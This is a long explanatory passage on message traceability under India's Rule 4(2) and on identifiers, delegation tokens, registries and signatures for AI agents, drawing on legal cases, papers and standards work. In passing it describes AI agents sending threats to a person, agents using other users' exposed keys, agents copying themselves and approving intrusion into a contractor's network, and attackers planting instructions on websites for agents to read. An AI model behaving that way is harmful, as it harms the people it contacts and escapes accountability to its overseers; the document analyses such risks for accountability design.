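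The day after WhatsApp sued, India's government replied that it would trace messages only for "very serious offences". The government added, according to Rediff's *New rules not against privacy* (2021), that Britain, the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Canada all require companies to allow lawful interception, and that India was asking for much less. India does ask for a name rather than the contents of messages, but the police already have the message when they ask who sent it, so they need only the name. Interception orders also usually cover a suspect's future messages, whereas tracing has to work for messages sent before anyone was a suspect.

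### Five years in court

WhatsApp filed its petition on the last day for complying with the rules. Supreme Today (2024) reports that the company asked the Delhi High Court to declare Rule 4(2) unconstitutional and to rule out criminal liability for ignoring it. The constitutional argument relies on the Puttaswamy case, in which India's Supreme Court made privacy a fundamental right. WhatsApp says the rule fails the test set in that case, which requires restrictions on privacy to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, according to JURIST's *India high court issues notice to government in WhatsApp challenge* (2021).

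*The Ministry and the Trace* (Grover, Rajwade and Katira, 2021), a legal and technical analysis from India's Centre for Internet and Society, argues that the ministry exceeded its powers. The ministry wrote the rules under the Information Technology Act, which Parliament passed, and it can only make rules that the act permits. The government answered the privacy argument in a statement that appears in Punekar News' *WhatsApp Willing To Share Data With Facebook But Not Help*, saying that no fundamental right is absolute and that tracing is a reasonable and proportionate restriction. The minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, also held WhatsApp responsible for reconciling privacy with public order. Republic World quotes him as saying, "It is WhatsApp's responsibility to find a technical solution."

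The case has moved slowly. By August 2024, the Internet Society had counted at least 20 lawsuits against the 2021 rules, at least three of which challenged tracing. The Supreme Court had transferred a batch of cases to the Delhi High Court that March. *WhatsApp has threatened to exit India if asked to break end-to-end encryption* (Agarwal, 2024) reports that WhatsApp told the court in April that it would leave India if it had to break its encryption. WhatsApp's petition is one of 24 that the court lists under *Foundation for Independent Journalism & Ors. versus Union of India & Anr* (2021). On 8 January 2026, two judges sent all 24 petitions to a different bench that would not include one of the two judges, and decided nothing else.

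Naregal (2026) reports in *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* that the challenge was still pending in August, and looks to Podchasov v. Russia for an answer. In that 2024 case, the European Court of Human Rights held that a legal duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it would weaken encryption for every user. The judgment does not bind Indian courts, and it concerned reading messages, which Rule 4(2) does not require.

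New rules in India, which could also help the government identify users, require messaging apps to stop working when somebody removes the phone's SIM card. Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum* (2026) reports that WhatsApp, which has more than 500 million users in India, privately resisted the rules. *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rule, Faces December 31 Deadline From Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that WhatsApp offered to restrict only high-risk users and that the government refused.

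A trace under Rule 4(2) ends at an account. SIM-binding can then connect that account to a phone company's customer, without any change to encryption. It would presumably also hinder an operator running hundreds of agents on separate accounts, who would need an active SIM for each. But everyone else would also have to keep their account tied to a SIM.

### Three ways to comply

The rule does not specify how a service should trace messages. Grover and colleagues examine three methods and conclude that each has serious drawbacks for usability, security and privacy.

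A service could drop end-to-end encryption and search everyone's messages for the earliest copy of a rumour. The search might even find copies that people had pasted into new messages. This would be the most effective method for the police but the worst for privacy, because the company, its employees and anyone who broke into its systems could read every conversation.

A service could instead keep encryption but store a hash of every message, a short string computed from the text. When the police brought it a message, the service would compute that message's hash and look for the earliest match. The Internet Society raises two objections, each to a different version of this idea.

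If the hash depends only on the text, *h* = H(*m*), every copy of a message has the same hash. This makes both tracing and surveillance possible. An official could compute the hash of a protest slogan and find everyone who had ever sent exactly those words, though the search would miss anyone who had changed a single letter.

If the hash also depends on the sender's and recipient's keys, so that *h* = H(*m*, sender, recipient), searching for a slogan is harder. But tracing then fails, because when Carl forwards Member Care's false warning to Dana, his message has a different hash from the one he received. A search for the hash of Dana's copy finds only Carl, whom message franking would have identified anyway.

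The last method, which V. Kamakoti, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, proposed in 2019, is to attach the originator's identity to the message in encrypted form. The service keeps the key and decrypts the identity when it receives an order. Users mark each message as forwardable or not. If a recipient forwards a message marked as not forwardable, the recipient becomes the originator, so a friend who forwarded a whistleblower's marked message would be blamed instead of the whistleblower.

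The Internet Society objects that a criminal could use a modified app to attach an innocent person's identity to a message, and that the service's keys would be a valuable target for dishonest employees and outside attackers. It also points out that tracing a message to someone's phone does not prove that the owner was using it.

Some governments have considered using only metadata, which would leave encryption intact. Brazil discussed this as a way to slow viral messages but did not adopt it. Metadata can show that a message is spreading quickly, but not whether it is a false rumour or a storm warning.

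### The civil-liberties argument

Opponents of the rule argue that nobody knows, when a message is sent, whether the police will later ask about it, so a service that must be able to trace any message has to prepare to trace them all. JURIST reports that WhatsApp told the court it would have to collect and store data about billions of messages a day. The government replied that ordinary users would notice no difference. *Indian Government defence of Information Technology Rules*, a rebuttal by the digital-rights organisation Access Now, rejects this. The government is right that most people would never be the subject of an order, but their messages would still carry tracing data, and they would have to trust every future official with access to it.

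The next claim is that people who depend on confidentiality would lose it. Bar and Bench's *Making messages traceable is against privacy, free speech* describes WhatsApp's argument that tracing would endanger journalists and activists, and that clients might stop confiding in their lawyers. A journalist's source is often the first person to send a message, and the rule would identify that person. The government answers that the list of offences is short and that tracing is a last resort. These limits would protect a source who exposed a company's unpaid taxes better than one who exposed an army's misconduct, since a government can describe the second leak as a threat to national security. No one knows how many people would stop speaking in confidence, because WhatsApp is predicting the effects of a system that does not yet exist.

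Tracing may also get people blamed for messages they only forwarded. The rule is designed to have this effect when a message comes from abroad. If a man in Dubai invents a rumour and his cousin in Delhi forwards it, the cousin is legally the first originator. The service would also have to know who was in India at the time, and the Internet Society says it could not be sure of this without intrusive location tracking. Even with tracking, the service could make mistakes, because people travel with Indian phone numbers and can disguise their location.

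The cybersecurity researcher Anand Venkatanarayanan told Analytics India Magazine that tracing destroys deniability and would create "massive scope" for fake originators, because anyone could frame anyone else. Treating a trace as only a lead, and requiring prosecutors to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, would protect an innocent person from conviction, but not necessarily from arrest or from months without their phone.

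Finally, opponents fear that tracing will spread to other countries and other offences. In *India's tussle with WhatsApp over usernames could set a bad precedent*, Bhattacharya (2026) reports experts' warnings about a separate dispute: if WhatsApp gives in over usernames, other governments may copy India's demands. The Internet Society adds that a service could not confine tracing to India, since Indians exchange messages with people elsewhere. Once the system existed, a government could extend it to another kind of offence just by amending the list of offences it covers. The disputes over usernames and SIM cards only partly support these fears. They show that the Indian government keeps asking for more ways to identify users, but not that it has misused a tracing power, which it does not yet have in practice.

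These drawbacks might be acceptable if tracing caught the people who start dangerous rumours. The Internet Society doubts it would, because those people can copy and paste a message, send a screenshot, or move to another app, leaving law-abiding users with the weaker one. But many offenders are careless, and an investigative method can be useful without catching everyone. The stronger objection is that applying a method to 500 million people is harder to justify if it adds little to what the police can already do.

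### Where Kobeissi and Green differ

In 2021, WhatsApp wrote in an article that experts had determined that tracing messages breaks end-to-end encryption. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer, objected that no such consensus existed. All the organisations WhatsApp cited were legal or social non-profits, and he knew of no open discussion of the question among cryptographers and no proof that a service must give up confidentiality to trace messages.

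Kobeissi suggested tracing messages with Facebook's franking stamps. The earliest stamp on a known text would identify its originator. He reasoned that this does not violate confidentiality in the way wiretapping does, because the police already know the text. He took no position on whether tracing was desirable.

Matthew Green agreed that "impossible" was too strong a word, but said that encryption protects both the content of a message and the identity of the person who sent it. The sender's identity can be sensitive even when the content is not. Suppose that everybody in Sweden has seen a picture mocking the king. A tyrannical Swedish government would gain nothing by learning that the picture exists, but it could punish the people who shared it. Knowing who sent a particular picture is also different from having ordinary metadata. A service may know that someone sent messages to 500 people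 last month without knowing that any of those messages mocked the king.

Green objected to only some kinds of tracing. The police can ask a recipient who sent them a message, then ask the sender where they got it, and so on. This doesn't break anyone's encryption, because each person is free to disclose what they know. The police want a law for cases where somebody refuses or has deleted the message. A compulsory system avoids this problem by collecting the evidence from everyone's phone in advance.

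Kobeissi and Green mostly agree about what cryptography can do, but they differ over what counts as confidential. For Kobeissi, a service preserves confidentiality if it learns no new text. Green thinks it breaks confidentiality if it can find out, without a participant's consent, who sent a known text. By Green's definition, no service could comply with Rule 4(2) and leave encryption intact, because the rule's purpose is to reveal who sent what. His definition seems closer to what people want from a private conversation. For example, a source who leaks a document expects the public to read it, and only needs to keep their own role secret.

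Green also complained that researchers were building surveillance systems and leaving the prevention of abuse to later papers. He thought traceback was especially bad because it exposed everyone who had forwarded a message. He also found it needlessly complicated if it relied on everyone using the official app, since Kamakoti's simpler method would then work too.

### What later designs can repair

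Cryptographers have since dealt with several of these objections. Source tracking identifies the original sender without exposing the people who forwarded the message. It also addresses WhatsApp's objection about storage, because the records stay on users' phones. The service fills in the sender's identity, so a modified app cannot insert someone else's. Two schemes also limit which messages anyone can trace. The 2025 scheme that Green helped design does this by the number of forwards, while the 2026 scheme by Wang, Xiang and colleagues uses the number of reports and requires outside approval.

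But designs that protect users better fit the Indian rule less well. Rule 4(2) sets no minimum number of forwards or reports, so a service that used either of the last two schemes would sometimes have to tell a court that it could not comply. With source tracking, if the first sender was the man in Dubai, the sealed record contains only his identity, while the rule requires his cousin's. To find the cousin, the service would need something like traceback, which exposes forwarders. The police would also need a copy of the message from a phone that had kept the sealed record, not just a screenshot.

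Cryptography cannot resolve some other objections. None of the schemes can identify who was holding the phone, follow a message that somebody retyped, or stop abuse that the law permits. Splitting the key among several organisations, as the 2026 scheme does, protects well against a corrupt official but much less against a bad law, which all of the organisations may have to obey.

### What users think about being untraceable

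The courts will decide whether the rule is proportionate, but its political future also depends on public opinion. In *User Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Untraceability in Messaging Platforms*, Griggio, Nelson and colleagues (2025) asked 189 people about "untraceability", which they define as preventing third parties from knowing who communicates with whom. This is broader than hiding the first sender of a message, but it raises the same conflict between privacy and accountability.

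The researchers recruited participants online between April and July 2024, 110 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in Spain, Germany, the United States, France and Ireland. Each participant read two invented stories, in random order. In one, a member of parliament called Alice wants to send a journalist proof of corruption in her party without leaving a trace of their contact. In the other, the police are trying to show that two suspects, who claim never to have met, planned a crime on a messaging app. Participants suggested features that would hide the contact, described the advantages and risks, and said whether all apps or none should have these features. Finally, they suggested how an app could help both Alice and the police.

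Most of the suggested features would not have hidden the contact. About half of the participants (52%) proposed some form of encryption in each story, but end-to-end encryption hides only the content of messages. For Alice's story, 47% suggested deleting messages, which removes evidence from the phones but does not stop anyone from observing the contact as it happens. Only 13% suggested hiding internet addresses. Another 38% wanted to hide names or accounts, and many of them seemed to assume that Alice and the journalist had to be anonymous to each other.

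Griggio and colleagues identified three attitudes to privacy. "Privacy fundamentalists" regarded privacy as a right for everyone and blamed criminals, not technology, for its misuse. "Safety fundamentalists" associated privacy with crime and saw monitoring as protection, especially for children and victims of abuse. "Optimists" supported privacy in general but wanted an exception for justice. One optimist would have let the police see messages only if a judge authorised it, a stricter condition than Rule 4(2) sets.

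The study cannot show how common these attitudes are. The researchers deliberately gave no counts, and stopped coding new answers after about 90 participants, when few new ideas were appearing. They acknowledge that their commitment to privacy influenced how they interpreted the answers. Nobody in the sample lived in India, and people who have seen a rumour lead to a killing, or a government pursue its critics, might answer differently.

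They call the optimists' exceptions impossible because a backdoor for the police could also serve criminals. That objection is sound against a master key that opens everyone's messages, but less convincing against a scheme that can reveal only one sender, and only if several independent organisations agree. Such a scheme still depends on those organisations being independent.

The researchers suggest presenting untraceability as "altruistic privacy", which people adopt to protect others, such as whistleblowers. This might appeal to people who think they have nothing to hide. But some participants who worried about safety were already thinking of others, because they feared that stalkers and bullies would send anonymous messages that victims could not block. This fear came partly from the same misunderstanding about who is anonymous to whom. A service can hide from outsiders that Member Care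 is writing to Dana and still show Dana which account is writing to her. She would not learn from the account's name whether an AI agent is using it, or whose agent it is.

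## What should an agent's identifier reveal, and to whom?

Dana can see that an account called Member Care threatened her, but not whether an AI agent wrote the messages or which company deployed it. An agent identifier, a label for an agent or for one running copy of it, could help because people can link other facts to it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up both that plane's history and facts about every plane of its type.

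### Which thing gets the label?

A label for the AI product the marketing firm used would cover both the agent that threatened Dana and many harmless ones, such as one a dentist might use only to remind patients of appointments. An account name would be more specific, but one customer may run dozens of agents. Chan and colleagues therefore label each running copy, such as a single chat session.

In their basic version, the model provider issues an identifier with two parts, one shared by every copy of the product and one unique to each copy. The provider links the identifier to the product's documentation, a database of incidents involving the product, and the identifiers of any agents that created this copy or were created by it. None of this names the operator, but if Dana gave the identifier to the provider, it could find the session and the account behind it directly. Without the identifier,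 the provider would have to search its logs for the threats she received.

Dana could see the identifier only if the messaging service passed it on. Chan and colleagues suggest that services display identifiers to the people an agent affects, for example behind an icon on a social media post.

An identifier could also link to the agent's standing instructions, its memory, its past incidents or its operator's verified name. Chan and colleagues would show different facts to different people, and suggest that only government authorities might be allowed to see the name. Some facts are hard to separate. For example, the firm's instructions to its agent would be valuable evidence for Dana, but they might also contain a list of former gym members.

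Security engineers tend to want a fuller record. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a useful record identifies the running copy of the agent, its operator, whoever authorised it, its tools, its permissions and how long they last. It also contains the evidence needed to reconstruct the agent's actions. All of this would help an investigator, but it would also help anyone who wanted to spy on the operator.

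### Who answers for an agent, and how it behaves

In their 2025 paper on infrastructure for agents, Chan and colleagues distinguish an agent's identifier from two things it might contain. Identity binding connects the agent to a person or company who can answer for it. Certification makes checkable claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use, how closely a person supervises it, or whether it deletes sensitive information after use.

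A certificate might confirm that somebody reviews an agent's messages without revealing who, and an agent bound to a well-known company might have no supervision at all. Dana needs the binding because she wants to know whom to hold accountable. A certificate would have been more useful to the messaging service before the threats, when it was deciding whether to let the agent contact strangers.

Certification can also damage confidentiality by exposing private messages to the certifier. In one of the 2024 paper's scenarios, a user wants to know whether an attacker has planted instructions in somebody else's agent. A trusted third party reads the agent's whole history, finds nothing wrong and adds a certificate to its identifier, so the user learns only that the agent passed. If the marketing firm's agent went through such a check, the third party would read Dana's replies. Chan and colleagues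 acknowledge the privacy problem and suggest testing the agent's behaviour instead, though a test might miss what a full history would show.

### Proving that an agent has permission

When an agent uses its owner's password, it looks like its owner to a website. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people instead give agents explicit authority that a website can verify. The proposal builds on the systems behind buttons such as "log in with Google".

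Suppose a traveller wants an agent to book a flight for less than $500.

1. The traveller logs in to a login provider, which issues a signed user token with information about them.
2. The traveller registers the agent with the login provider. An agent token holds the agent's identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits.
3. The traveller signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
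4. The agent presents the tokens to the airline, which checks that they are genuine, belong together and cover the booking.

The airline learns that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent acts for, and what the agent is allowed to do. The user token may identify the traveller only by an email account, or by a stronger form of identification. The traveller can also add a summary of the agent's goal, so the airline can direct the agent to the right part of its site. Someone who uses an agent at work and at home could issue separate credentials for each, and services could reject a request that mixes the two.

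The tokens prove that a person authorised an agent, but not that the person wanted a particular act. If an employee of the marketing firm had signed a token allowing the agent to message former gym members, Dana's complaint would lead to the firm. But the same permission would cover both a polite reminder and a threat, and the token would not identify the gym that bought the campaign.

A court does not always need such proof. South and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Nobody doubted whose chatbot it was, and the judge rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's own digital services. Tokens are more useful when an agent approaches a stranger and claims to represent somebody.

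South and colleagues warn that the login provider in this system could track an agent across services and build a detailed profile, because it handles every login. They describe an alternative in which the agent carries signed credentials and shows each service only the facts that service needs, without a central provider watching. This protects privacy better, but developers would have to rebuild, for the new credentials, the well-tested ways to renew and cancel permissions that existing login systems already have.

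### An agent with a number plate

At a two-day workshop on infrastructure for agents in August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators, standards bodies and industry designed a system in which a service can know that somebody is responsible for an agent without knowing who. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the system in the online magazine AI Frontiers.

An independent registry records which person or company is responsible for the agent and gives the agent a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Hadfield and colleagues compare this identifier to a licence plate, which means little by itself but which the registry can trace to a legal person when there is a reason to.

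The registry also holds a profile of the agent, which should normally include the models and companies behind the agent, the tests it has undergone, the person or company it acts for, and what it may do and with whose approval. Some profiles might add the agent's purpose. A service decides how much to check. For a cheap purchase it might ignore identity, for a larger one it might confirm that the identifier exists, and before a big money transfer it might ask for proof of authority. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive facts and release them only through a legal process after the agent has caused harm.

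Everybody who sees a car sees the same licence plate, so the comparison with a plate obscures the choice of whether to give each service a different identifier. In login systems, "pairwise" usually means that each service does receive a different one, so two services cannot match their records simply by comparing identifiers. The article doesn't specify how often an agent would change identifiers, although much of the design's privacy depends on that. Like South and colleagues' login provider, the registry can also learn which agents deal with which services if services have to query it.

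| Design | What a service sees | Who can name the operator | Who can link an agent's acts at different services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic identifier (Chan and colleagues, 2024) | Identifier, product documentation, product incidents, related agents | Model provider, through the account | Model provider, and services that compare identifiers |
| Authenticated delegation (South and colleagues) | That it is an agent, whom it acts for, its permissions | The service and the login provider, as far as the user token identifies the person | Login provider, and services that compare tokens |
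| Workshop design (Hadfield and colleagues) | Anything from nothing to selected parts of the profile | Registry, or a third party that holds the name | Registry, and services if the agent shows them the same identifier |

### Copies, mergers and sub-agents

Unlike a person, who has one body for life, an agent can be copied in seconds. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) warns against tying an identity to a device or a running program, because the identity disappears when the agent moves. It also warns against giving every brief copy a long-lived identity, which adds complexity and creates privacy problems.

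Chan and colleagues suggest rules for the commonest cases:

- A saved session that a user reopens keeps its identifier, because its past incidents may still explain its behaviour.
- If a user splits a session into two branches, each branch gets a new identifier with a link to the original.
- If a user combines two agents into one, the new agent gets its own identifier with links to both, since the originals may carry on separately.
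- If a customer trains the product further on their own data, the part of the identifier that names the product changes.

These rules depend on the model provider noticing what has happened. A user can break the link to an old conversation by pasting it into a new session, just as pasting a message instead of forwarding it defeats tracing. The provider could look for similar text across a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and would reserve it for high-stakes uses. If an operator combines agents from two providers on their own computer, neither provider can see the combination.

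Copies can also share an identifier. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) notes that if somebody copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies have the same identifier. Unless something coordinates them, each may act as the only rightful continuation of the original. An investigator could then mistake the acts of two agents for those of one. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which a copy that branches off counts as a new agent and gets no more authority than the original had. Retiring an agent also retires all its descendants, so no forgotten sub-agent keeps working.

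Reliable labels for each copy would have helped investigators tell OpenAI's agents apart after the Hugging Face attack, but they would not have settled how to divide responsibility among 700 of them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate this problem in *How to Count AIs* with an invented case set in 2030. An AI agent offers to speed up its user's internet connection, and the user accepts. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents based on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI visits the user, whose home network has been using a defence contractor's network. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

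Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need. "Thin" identity connects each act to a responsible human. "Thick" identity sorts agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agents themselves. They think thin identity is not enough, because even careful operators cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. A penalty must also reach the right agent. If the law always punishes Anna when her twin sister Betty misbehaves, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop.

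This argument works only if agents have goals stable enough for a penalty to influence their behaviour, and someone would have to work out which copies share those goals. Dana doesn't need it, because thin identity would lead her to the marketing firm, which can apologise, change its agent's instructions and pay compensation.

Sub-agents make it harder to establish even a minimal identity. In another of the 2024 paper's scenarios, a fraudster's agent creates sub-agents at several model providers, and each makes scam phone calls. The telephone company records the sub-agents' identifiers, which link back to the original agent, so the police can connect the calls and find the fraudster through the providers' logs. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also do this with internet addresses, so identifiers may only save time. A fraudster could also choose providers that do not issue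 identifiers.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, says the last service in a chain of delegation should be able to verify every step back to the original user. This would make a good audit trail, but it could also tell a minor supplier whom the whole job was for, when the supplier needed to know only that the request was authorised. The report calls withdrawing permission a largely unsolved problem. If the user cancels the first agent's authority, there may be no immediate way to stop sub-agents whose credentials work without contacting the issuer. One precaution is to limit each credential to a small number of uses.

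### Agents without an identifier

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware has no provider to issue an identifier. Chan and colleagues leave the details of this case to future work but suggest a free, automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. South and colleagues' delegation tokens also work for agents that people run themselves, but both approaches require the operator's cooperation.

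A service could refuse to deal with unlabelled agents, but it would first have to recognise them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* points out that some agents operate a web browser as a person would, and so bypass the controls that services place on software. Such an agent, if unlabelled, looks like a human customer. Chan and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that the puzzles websites use to detect bots are unreliable. A service that demanded better proof would have to demand it from human customers too, and Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that this creates friction for people who have to show they are not agents.

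A missing identifier would become suspicious only once most honest agents had one. Secure web connections became normal in a similar way, largely because browsers began to warn people about sites without them. If messaging services had required identifiers, the marketing firm would probably have complied, since it never tried to hide. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had switched between model providers to avoid scrutiny and probably would not have complied.

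### A flight, an illness and a job interview

In December 2026, shortly after an internet standards meeting in San Francisco discussed how to identify AI agents, the digital-identity consultant Heather Flanagan asked what identifying them would reveal about their users. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) gives the example of someone looking for a flight. Anyone observing this person's ordinary web browsing might learn that they had visited several airline sites, while an observer of their agent's instructions might learn that they need a flight that accommodates a medical condition, have a set budget, and want to attend a job interview without their employer finding out.

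Nobody involved in the booking needs to know all of this, but designers have reasons to pass on each kind of information. A summary of the agent's goal helps a website direct the agent, a spending limit prevents mistakes, and a record of who authorised what helps to settle disputes. South and colleagues' delegation token and the workshop's agent profile can both contain a goal. Flanagan worries about who could eventually combine all this information.

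Companies can still profile a traveller whose name is hidden if the agent shows every service the same identifier, such as A71. Suppose the airline records that A71 asked for help with medical equipment, a recruitment site records that A71 confirmed an interview on Thursday, and a pharmacy records a repeat prescription for A71. If the three companies compare their records, they have a profile of one person's health and career plans. A taxi order from A71 to a home address would then be enough to find the traveller's name.

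*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) finds that China's national identity system for agents hides people's names but still allows an agent's activity to be linked. Each agent has a stable public identifier so that others can reach it, and services that cooperate can use that identifier to combine their records. The agent's behaviour may then reveal the person behind it. For example, an agent that books appointments for one household reveals which household it serves. The paper concludes that no identity system can prevent behaviour from revealing this. Sub-agents that share their parent's cryptographic keys can also be linked to one another.

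Some designers think it is useful to combine information about an agent across settings. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lets an agent show each service only selected facts, but also defines a "total identity" that combines everything about the agent from every setting where it operates. This could help an auditor understand an agent that works in several industries, but a personal assistant's total identity would be close to a file on its user.

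Giving each service a different identifier makes profiles harder to build, but it also makes some harmful agents harder to stop. In another scenario from the 2024 paper, an agent malfunctions and disrupts several websites, including forums that it fills with spam. The model provider receives several complaints about the same identifier, investigates, and can shut the agent down. If each website had seen a different identifier, the websites could not have learned by comparing records that the same agent was disrupting them all. The provider or a registry would have to be able to link the agent's actions across websites, because the websites no longer could.

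A service's reasons for identifying agents determine how much linking is justified. Flanagan lists liability, security and more efficient service, but also commercial interests, since an agent that buys exactly what its user wants never looks at an advertisement. A service may therefore ask for more identifying information than safety requires. Often it needs to know only that an agent has permission, which the agent can prove without revealing who granted it.

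Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that attackers could use leaked records of identifiers to learn which agents are worth attacking and which websites those agents visit often. An attacker could then plant instructions on those sites for the agents to read.

### Could identifiers become a tool of mass control?

Critics of the 2024 proposal fear that whoever issues identifiers will also decide which agents are safe enough to have one. To judge an agent's safety, the issuer would need to know its model, stored knowledge and task. For a personal agent, this information could include its user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. Governments would want to control the issuer, and much of the world's population lives under unaccountable governments. Under such a government, a safety measure first adopted in a democracy could become a central surveillance system.

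This fear is partly about something the proposal does not require. In its basic version, the model provider generates an identifier automatically when a user starts a session, and nobody has to approve the task. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums of money or contact people, and want services to stay open to agents without identifiers. Hadfield and colleagues say companies could start with existing standards, without a new law or government body.

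But the critics are right that such limits may not last. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that governments could force providers to reveal users, or try to impose rules on particular agents. They also expect pressure to attach more information to identifiers once they exist, which could lead to harmful rankings of users. A private registry would not prevent this if a government could order it to hand over its records.

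The critics propose requiring full identifiers only for the agents of businesses and governments. A personal agent would carry its user's account name and perhaps its model version, and learning more would require a court order. This puts the heavier burden on organisations, which have more power and less claim to privacy. The rule would cover the marketing firm's agent, but a fraudster could present a scam agent as a personal one. And if a personal agent showed the same account name everywhere, services could use it to build a profile as easily as with A71, and more easily than with an identifier that changed every session.

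### False, stolen and borrowed identifiers

Few services have tried agent identifiers on a large scale, so most evidence of how they might fail comes from older systems. TRUSTe (later renamed TrustArc) sold privacy certificates to websites. Chan and colleagues cite research from 2014 showing that the company often did not carry out the checks it advertised. An earlier study by Edelman, from 2009, found that sites with a TRUSTe certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, probably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal of approval. Operators of dubious agents would have the same incentive.

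Facts linked to an identifier can also be wrong without anyone lying. OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-4 after publishing the model's safety documentation, but Chan and colleagues found in April 2024 that OpenAI had not updated the documentation. Anyone who followed a link to it from an agent's identifier would have read about an older version.

Some identifiers prove little because anyone can get one. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, adopted a method that lets any program register itself and receive credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls this a critical security flaw because it produces large numbers of anonymous clients. An operator could also abandon an identifier with a bad record and start a new agent. Blocking the copy that threatened Dana would therefore achieve little unless the block also covered the firm's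 account.

Theft is the best-documented danger. When OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face users' exposed keys, the records pointed to those users. Chan and colleagues warn that the same could happen with agent identifiers, and that a falsely accused person may lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed. They conclude that an identifier should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

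An operator can also lend an identifier to someone else. The borrower's misconduct would damage the lender's reputation, which may discourage some people, but not someone selling access to an identifier they no longer need. An operator could also keep the identifier and use it to buy things for someone else, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. Chan and colleagues think such transfers would be hard to track or prevent, and leave to future research how common and damaging they would be.

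Strict checks would reduce some of these abuses, but they would also shut people out. People who run their own agents might have to hire a provider or lose access to services. If services used information about users to predict fraud, they might unfairly reject some groups, just as software that detects abusive language has wrongly penalised African American English. And if agents with identifiers came to deal mainly with one another, people might have to accept the privacy risks to take part. Flanagan mentions people who need an agent to navigate websites because of a disability. They may be unable to use a site that refuses unlabelled agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that services limit the number of requests an unlabelled agent can make rather than block it, which would slow a spammer far more than someone booking a single appointment.

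## What does an agent's signature prove?

Any program that requests a web page can claim to be a well-known company's agent in its User-Agent string, the text that identifies software to a website. Websites therefore also look at IP addresses, but a cloud company may rent the same address to a careful developer one month and a spammer the next. If each request carried a digital signature, websites could check the program's claim.

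The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. In October 2025 it approved a charter for a working group to standardise ways for automated visitors to identify themselves to websites meant for people, according to its *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the method the group is developing. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which runs a protective layer in front of other companies' websites, and Major works at Google. The group adopted their text as a working draft on 1 September 2026, four months after it had planned to submit a finished specification.

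### How a website checks the signature

Suppose the marketing firm's agent also posts on a neighbourhood web forum, where it accuses Dana of not paying her debts. The agent signs its requests.

1. The firm creates a private key *sk* and a matching public key. It publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When the agent sends a request to the forum, it computes *σ* = Sign(*sk*, site, key address, start, expiry, fingerprint). The site is the forum's name, and the fingerprint is a short value computed from the public key. Meunier and Major recommend that a signature expire within 24 hours.
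3. The agent sends *σ* and these details along with the request.
4. The forum fetches the list of public keys from the key address over a secure connection, picks the key with the right fingerprint, and checks *σ*. It keeps a copy of the list, so it can check later requests without fetching the list again.

The forum can then use the key address as a name for the agent. It can count, slow down or block the agent's requests, as it would with requests from an IP address. The firm can replace its keys without changing this name, because the address stays the same.

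The forum has to check that the key comes from the address in the request. If it recognised keys by their fingerprints alone, an agent could sign with its own key, give another company's address, and get that company blamed. Meunier and Major point out that the company couldn't detect or stop this, because the forum would never contact the company's website.

### What the forum then knows

If the check succeeds, somebody with access to one of the keys at that address signed those details. According to Meunier and Major, the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request.

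The forum may not even have proof of what the agent wrote. The accusation against Dana is in the body of the request, which the signature does not have to cover. An agent can add a hash of the body and sign that too, but Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and hashing would slow down agents that send large files. That is sensible for recognising search engines but poor for settling who wrote an accusation, since the firm could admit that its agent contacted the forum and still deny that the agent wrote the accusation.

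The key may also belong to a company Dana has never heard of. If the firm rents its agent from a software vendor, the vendor may sign the requests of all its customers' agents, and an investigator would need the vendor's customer records to find the firm. The IETF's charter excludes authenticating the person an agent works for. Meunier and Major also advise against giving an individual a key, because websites could use it to track that person. A signature therefore usually identifies a company, by design, and an investigator has to find the person some other way.

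A signature also cannot show what anyone intended, because an agent that misunderstood its instructions signs its requests the same way as one that followed them.

Some requests carry two signatures. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent fetches a page through a browser that another company runs. Both sign the request, and the browser's signature covers the agent's. The website can tell that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. Meunier and Major leave chains of delegation to other specifications.

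Web Bot Auth would not help with the forty messages on Dana's phone, because the charter covers only web requests to sites meant for people. An operator can also abandon a key address that has a bad record, as with other identifiers, or not sign at all. Meunier and Major accept this, since they designed the method for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

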